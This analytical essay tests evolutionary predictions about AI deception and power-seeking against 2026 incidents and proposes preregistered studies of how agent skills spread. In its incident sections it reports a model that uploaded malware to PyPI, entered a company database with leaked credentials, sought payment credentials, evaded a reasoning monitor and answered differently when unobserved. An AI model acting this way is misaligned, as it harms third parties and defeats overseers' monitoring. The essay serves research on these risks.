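The claim about deception is the best to work through in full, because Hendrycks names both a trait and a reason for it to spread. In section 4.2.1, he writes that most AIs may at first be unable to hide dangerous behavior. People will be less likely to switch off the few that can hide it, so "the deceptive trait will tend to become more common over time".

To score this prediction, a researcher has to add a population, a measure and a date. For example, they could track the share of test runs in which successive Claude models mislead their overseers, up to the end of 2026. Ideally the researcher would have made this choice in 2023. Choosing Claude now because Anthropic has published comparisons limits the result to one developer, which puts unusual effort into measuring such behavior.

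The most relevant evidence is the incident involving Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had told the model in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The model uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python users install software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used a password or key leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

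Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that everything was simulated. Anthropic tested this by rerunning the model from various points in the record with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that saw single pieces of the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to conclude that the system was real.

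Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning". It resembles the self-deception that Hendrycks describes in section 4.2.2, where an AI passes an honesty check because it sincerely reports a false belief. The model never tried to hide what it had done, so this is not a clear case of deception. When Anthropic later checked the transcript with a monitor that reads models' reasoning, the monitor missed the attack because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. However, Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers, which is some evidence of insincerity.

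Hendrycks described a real type of failure, but he predicted that it would become more common. Anthropic compared its production models since the Claude 4 series on a new test of biased reasoning that it had kept out of training. The behavior had generally declined and was least common in Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for each of the two newer models.

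On the first score, the claim did not come true in this line of models. This conclusion deserves only modest confidence, because Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed the problem in Mythos 5. The claim is about models that hide their behavior well, and such a model would also score low on the new test, so a falling score can't completely refute the claim.

The second score depends on why biased reasoning arose and why it declined. Anthropic found no single cause for the behavior. It appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more frequent as training went on. Additional alignment training reduced it, which suggests that redesign caused the decline. There is no evidence that models with more biased reasoning stayed in service longer or had more successors.

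A likelihood ratio can express how much this evidence should change the researcher's estimate. Suppose the researcher thinks a measured decline was 30% likely if selection is the main influence on deception and 60% likely if redesign is, a ratio of 0.5. If these are the only candidates and the researcher gave selection a 20% probability before seeing the evidence, that probability falls to 11%. These percentages are judgments, and someone who expects successful deceivers to pass every test would put the 30% and 60% closer together.

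### Choosing examples after the event

A scorer who started from the worst incident, the PyPI attack, could reach the opposite verdict. Anthropic had reported milder cases in earlier system cards, the documents that describe a model's behavior at release. Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' passwords and keys through low-level access to running programs, and Claude Fable 5 had rationalized price-fixing in a simulated business. These incidents come from different tasks, and listing them in order before the PyPI attack makes them look like a steady escalation only because the list leaves out the newer models that did better.

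The number of cases searched also matters, because someone who searches enough transcripts can find an example of almost any behavior. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in July, and its first three incidents came from six of them, or about one run in 23,500. A scorer should therefore use rates on a fixed test wherever they exist.

Even this low figure is hard to interpret because it covers runs in which a model might have reached the internet. Many of those models probably had no opportunity to attack anyone, so the rate among models that were actually connected could be much higher.

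### Power-seeking in the 2026 incidents

Hendrycks expects power-seeking AIs to spread because an AI with more resources can achieve more and be adopted more widely. Mythos 5 did look for resources when it needed a phone number to open an email account. It tried to pay for a number by using payment credentials and looking for cryptocurrency. Neither worked, and it switched to a free email service.

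The attack's bad outcome is not enough to show that selection caused it. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no coordination between models. The malicious package did not copy the model or keep it in service longer, so the attack was not selfish in Hendrycks's sense.

Boudry and Friederich mention a simpler explanation, *instrumental convergence*. Money, access and continued operation are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system may seek them even if it has no evolutionary history. A model rewarded in training for finishing difficult tasks would have reason to look for money when a task seemed to require it. Selection would become the better explanation if models that seized resources were later copied more often than equally capable models that didn't seize them.

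The incidents also don't show that AI has escaped human control over its reproduction. Boudry and Friederich warn in section 5 that human error might release AI systems to compete without supervision. A human error did connect these models to the internet, but each incident involved a single model that left no descendants there. Other research has found that some AI systems can copy themselves to other computers, but nobody has shown that these copies form an evolving population.

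### Whether competition leaves developers a choice

Hendrycks argues in section 2.5.2 that competition has been eroding safety and may continue to. His examples of safety properties are transparency, modular design and mathematical guarantees. Chess programs like IBM's Deep Blue had all three, but developers gave up these properties when they moved to deep learning.

Transparency has since improved in some ways and worsened in others. Many models now write out their reasoning, and Anthropic investigated the incidents mainly by reading it, although models don't write down everything that affects their behavior. But Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", so competition reduced what the public could learn about a safety question. Ordinary competition explains this well, since firms kept trade secrets long before AI.

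The training pauses of autumn 2026 are a more direct test. In section 4.3.1, Hendrycks imagines leaders at war who accept a 10% chance of losing control of their AI weapons because holding back means certain defeat. If AI companies faced anything like this choice, none would stop work voluntarily.

Two AI companies paused or delayed training. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access (*Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI, 2026). On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

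These decisions count against the strongest version of the claim, in which competition leaves developers no choice. They are weak evidence against a milder version, because the pauses were short and probably set the developers back little. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic also continued its smaller-scale research.

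Anthropic has also called for a "coordinated, verifiable approach" to slowing frontier development. A company would have less need for its rivals to slow down if it could do so indefinitely without losing ground. Anthropic's call fits Hendrycks's view that coordination is needed to relieve competitive pressure, but economists would expect such a call in any race where each firm fears being the only one to stop.

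A longer pause would be more informative. If a company stopped for a year, lost most of its customers to less careful rivals and developers began building on those rivals' models instead, selection would have worked against caution. It would have favored caution if customers stayed or moved to the cautious company. By December 2026 neither pause had lasted long enough to show a difference in customers or in which models developers built on.

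### How well Boudry and Friederich did

Boudry and Friederich expected developers to try to remove systems that showed signs of selfishness or deceit, which would put those systems at a reproductive disadvantage. Anthropic responded in this way, adding tests based on the incidents, expanding alignment training and looking for training tasks that rewarded bad behavior. The lower rates in newer models suggest this is working, although 30% is still high for a severely harmful action.

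The improvement doesn't show the disadvantage they described. They quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who wrote that a system that didn't do what we want would "soon die out". Mythos 5 was the worst model in Anthropic's comparison, yet Anthropic followed it with Mythos 5.1. If the names reflect descent, the worst model left a successor in which Anthropic corrected the behavior, which is a within-lineage change in terms of the Price equation. Design explains this change without selection by breeders or an open environment.

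They also expected that buyers, regulators and courts could make safety profitable. They cite nuclear power, which became one of the safest sources of energy even though critics predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would lower safety standards. For AI, there is little evidence either way. Cheating rates differ widely between models, but without matching data on use, nobody can tell whether buyers are leaving the models that cheat most.

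Government testers have had some influence. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. The report led Anthropic to open another investigation. But both companies paused voluntarily, so the pauses don't show that regulators can make developers slow down.

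The Claude record also fails to meet Boudry and Friederich's standard for a Darwinian explanation of deception, which is that deception rises gradually over many generations and developers do not stop it. But the record covers only a few generations, so it is much better evidence about Anthropic's recent models than about what AI developers in general can prevent.

### Claims that need more time

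Hendrycks's main conclusion is conditional. In section 5, he writes that AIs will at some point be fitter than humans and that a survival-of-the-fittest dynamic could then follow in the long run. He allows that altruistic AIs might be the fittest, though he thinks this unlikely. Because his claim is about the long run, three years without an AI takeover do not refute it.

The conditions could also change quickly. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no bottlenecks that would stop AI research from speeding up further. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build better AIs that then do the same. If people stopped deciding which AIs to build next, evidence from 2023 to 2026 would be a poor guide to what followed.

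A scorer should still judge the other claims without waiting for the long run. Hendrycks wrote that competition had already been eroding safety and that the most influential AIs were getting more and more freedom. Both statements describe trends as already under way in 2023, so evidence from the next three years counts for or against them. The deception claim has no deadline, but a scorer could set one now, such as five more generations of a named model line, and choose the test in advance.

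## Choosing tests that can be run now

Most of the 2023 predictions provided no evidence for selection because nobody had recorded which AI systems people copied and which they dropped. A researcher planning a test today can start with cases where such records exist. The records have to include variants that nobody copied, the trait should be easy to measure, and selection has to predict a result that competing explanations don't.

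*Agent skills* are the population that best fits these requirements. A skill is a folder with a file called SKILL.md, which contains instructions for an AI agent on how to do a particular kind of task. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and developers share skills mostly by copying the folders. The table ranks five predictions from easiest to hardest to check.

| Prediction | Data and who holds them | Sample and time | For selection | Against selection |
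|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People copy skills with risky permissions more than similar skills without them | Edit histories, public on GitHub | About 10,500 pairs, nine months | An advantage above 20%, though most developers reject the permission when asked | An advantage below 20%, or one that developers' preferences explain |
| 2. Flattering open-weight models have more derivatives than plain siblings | Family trees, public on Hugging Face | At least 3,000 pairs, a few months | An advantage above 20%, though users prefer the plain model | An advantage below 20%, or one that users' preferences explain |
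| 3. Use shifts toward models that cheat more | Cheating rates are public, but developers, cloud providers and routing services hold the shares of use | All widely used models at two or more dates, about a year | Models that cheat gain users from equally cheap and capable rivals | They gain none, or only because of price or ability |
| 4. Companies keep prompts that hide an agent's mistakes | Private deployment logs | About 1,600 prompts, a year | These prompts have more successors, and nobody asked for mistakes to stay hidden | They have no more successors than others |
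| 5. AIs that copy themselves become better at evading control | No known population | Cannot start yet | Evasive copies leave more descendants for several generations | Evasive copies leave no more descendants than others |

The sibling comparison can use models that are already more than a year old, so the researcher doesn't have to wait for derivatives to appear. Testing the models would take the most effort. At 500 false statements per model, 3,000 pairs would produce three million answers to score.

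Limited access to data and the small number of models both make it hard to test for selection using models' shares of use. With 20 models, the correlation between cheating and growth has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, so a single comparison could easily miss moderate selection.

A company could check the fourth prediction with its own logs. If 40% of ordinary prompts and 48% of prompts that hide mistakes have a successor within a year, the company would need about 1,600 prompts, half of each kind, to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference.

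### What the registries record

Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues (2026), in *GitSkills*, found 3,797,117 skill files in 282,200 public repositories in July 2026. About half were exact copies of another file. No registry covers all of them, but several cover a part:

- skills.sh lists skills that people have installed with its tool, and counts the installs. Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026), in *From Registry to Repository*, describe it as the main community registry.
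- SkillsMP collects skill files from GitHub automatically. It listed 1,640,440 on June 6, 2026, according to *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026).
- ClawHub, the registry for an agent called OpenClaw, keeps versions and download counts. ClawHub also has a companion registry for SOUL.md files, which people use to share agent personas.
- Cloud companies sell private catalogs for an organization's own agents and skills. AWS (2026) made its catalog generally available in August, and Google Cloud's *Agent Registry release notes* (2026) describe fixed revisions of each skill.

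Most of these registries record parentage poorly or not at all. Agent Skills' *Specification*, which defines the file format, has no field for a parent. ClawHub labels some skills as duplicates of others, but OpenClaw's *HTTP API* gives a skill's origin as "unavailable" unless ClawHub itself traced it to GitHub. Skill Graph, a small registry, does record the origin of a skill that someone has forked (copied in order to change it).

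In April 2026, GitHub (2026) launched an installer that writes the source repository and version into each skill it installs. This information would be a good record of each skill's parentage if it lasted, but the matching publishing tool removes it when someone republishes the skill, according to GitHub's manual page *gh-skill-publish* (2026).

Researchers can recover much of the missing history. Seddik (2026), in *Skill Constellations*, used GitHub's edit histories to date 2,193,119 cases of a repository acquiring a skill. Where an installer had recorded the date, the reconstructed date was within a week of it 94.6% of the time. The method identified the recorded source in only 26.7% of cases, because it usually selects a large catalog that held the same skill. Researchers can therefore use these data for tests that depend on which version someone copied, but not for tests that depend on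 whom they copied it from.

Seddik flagged skills that include executable programs, pre-approve tools or contain risky instructions for the agent. Flagged skills reached 28.6% of repositories, compared with 41.1% when the flags were assigned at random. This gap is consistent with selection against risk, but it could also arise if flagged skills are clustered in the same catalogs. For example, if 100 repositories copy each catalog, ten flagged skills in one catalog reach 100 repositories, while ten spread across separate catalogs could reach 1,000.

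By contrast, Seddik also found that modified copies gained the ability to run commands more often than they lost it. The gain came from owners switching to another version of the skill. Biased editing doesn't explain it, because owners' edits added and removed abilities about equally often. The gain could reflect selection, if people prefer to copy versions that run commands, or design, if the original developers added commands to their newer versions.

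### The evolvability risk assessment

Rana and Singh want developers and regulators to ask both how capable an AI system is and whether it could become a lineage. Their assessment checks the agent and the software around it for five properties. Each property requires its own records, which would make particular tests possible.

| Property | Records needed | Test they would allow |
|---|---|---|
| The system can replicate or create new instances by itself | Who or what started each copy | Whether people still control copying |
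| Prompts, memories, tools, code or other parts persist from one version to the next | Each version's parent and contents | How strongly copies inherit a trait |
| Rewriting, fine-tuning, merging or self-modification creates variation | What each change added or removed | Whether editing pushes the trait in one direction |
| Rewards, benchmarks, engagement, sales, survival or evasion create selection pressure | Each version's copies, retirement date and reason for retirement | Whether carriers of the trait leave more successors |
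| The system has access to browsers, cloud computers, robots or other outside resources | Independent logs of high-risk actions | Whether copies appear outside the company's systems |

Rana and Singh ask for lineage records that cover prompts, memories, merges, tool libraries, adapters, reward models and deployment settings. If a company also recorded how many times each variant was copied, including variants that were never copied, it could calculate both terms of the Price equation for its own agents. An outside evaluator could do the calculation and publish only the totals, which would keep the company's prompts private.

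Rana and Singh would also tie release decisions to thresholds. For example, an agent could not acquire cloud computers or deploy itself without supervision, and developers would have to be able to revoke each variant. Most of these thresholds are yes-or-no rules, and Rana and Singh don't say how much heritability or copying would be too much.

The assessment can show that a system could evolve, but not that it is evolving. Continual Harness, the example given of why the assessment is urgent, is an agent that rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory during one long run. If nobody copies the agent, those changes are learning rather than evolution.

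### A test to register in advance

The skill format has an optional field that lists tools the agent may use without asking. An entry can allow a few commands or every command. Allowing every command makes a skill run without interruptions, so it may seem to work better, but the user loses the chance to stop a harmful command. Selection could therefore favor the permission even if most developers would reject it when asked. A researcher could register the following plan in January 2027:

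- Trait: the skill pre-approves every shell command, meaning any text command to the computer.
- Population: pairs of versions of the same skill on public GitHub on January 31, 2027. One version has the trait and the other doesn't, and the rest of their text is at least 95% identical. The repositories that hold them match in age, number of skills and past copies.
- Fitness: the number of new owners who add an exact copy of a version by July 31. Commits (saved sets of changes) that add ten or more skills don't count, because the owner probably copied a whole catalog.
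- Baseline: 10,000 random swaps of the trait labels within pairs. The researcher also repeats the analysis for a harmless difference, such as the author's name. An advantage there would mean that the matching had failed.
- Rival predictions: under design, learning or drift, people copy both versions about equally often. Under demand, they copy the version with the trait more often, and most of 400 surveyed developers choose it when they see the difference explained. Under selection without demand, they copy it more often although most of the surveyed developers choose the other version.
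- Threshold: the researcher divides the copies of versions with the trait by the copies of versions without it. A 95% confidence interval entirely above 1.2 counts for selection, and one entirely below 1.2 counts against it. Any other interval gives no verdict. A verdict for selection also requires a clear majority against the trait in the survey, and at least 80% of the copies must still have the trait on July 31.
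- Stopping date: July 31, 2027, whatever the results look like by then. The researcher publishes them by September 30.

The threshold of 1.2 excludes effects too small to matter soon. For example, a 5% advantage would raise a trait's frequency from 10% to only 16% in eleven generations.

The number of pairs depends on how unevenly people copy skills:

pairs needed = 2 × (1/m + 1/k) / (ln 1.2 / 3.24)²

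- m is the average number of new owners per version.
- k measures evenness, and a lower value means that a few versions get most of the copies. Seddik found a k of 0.086 for copying between repositories.
- 3.24 comes from using a 95% interval and requiring a 90% chance of a verdict.

If m is 0.2 and k is 0.086, the test needs about 10,500 pairs to have a 90% chance of a verdict against selection when the trait has no effect, and a 90% chance of a verdict for selection when the true advantage is 44%. If the true advantage is near 20%, the test would usually give no verdict. The figure of 3,000 pairs for the sibling comparison comes from the same formula, with an m of 0.21. It assumes no unevenness beyond chance, so the real number is probably higher.

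Nobody knows whether 10,500 suitable pairs exist, but the researcher can count them in Seddik's data before registering the plan. If there are only a quarter as many, the threshold would have to rise from 20% to 44%. The researcher shouldn't use this older data for the test itself, because they chose the trait after seeing Seddik's published results on risky skills.

The researcher should also save a snapshot of the population every week. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that 21,800 skills listed in marketplaces had disappeared from their repositories. If owners deleted risky skills after a security warning, a single count in July would miss many of the copies.

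A separate study of edits would show how the permission first enters skills. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agent Skills Evolve*, used a language model to label the apparent motives for changes to 84,200 skills. They kept only skills with more than three commits, so their data suit a study of editing better than one of copying. Few of the changes that developers made for security reasons reduced the risks that scanners detected. A risky trait can therefore persist simply because developers' attempts to remove it fail.

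Even if a test found no selection for a risky permission, the permission could still become common, because most skills spread in catalogs and a popular catalog might happen to include it. The permission would then be selected only as a side effect of the catalog's popularity.

### Predictions that have to wait

Nobody can yet test the claims about AIs that reproduce without human decisions, because nobody has found an evolving population of them. Researchers could create such a population only inside a sealed environment, and what they found there might not hold outside it.

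Developers can already build a way to notice the change early. Rana and Singh propose signed variants and independent logs, which would let an evaluator count unapproved copies. The figure to watch is the average number of new working copies each unapproved copy makes. If it is above one, the population grows without human help. The count would probably be too low, because the copies best at evading control would also be the most likely to remove their signatures or avoid the logs.

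Frontier model lines are hard to test because there are so few, and waiting doesn't add more lines. Records of the candidate models that developers trained and rejected would help more, since researchers could then compare many models for each release.

Hendrycks predicts that AIs will take over the choice of which AIs to build next. To test this, developers would have to start recording who or what made each decision to train, release or retire a model. Without these records, nobody can reconstruct a baseline for 2026 later.
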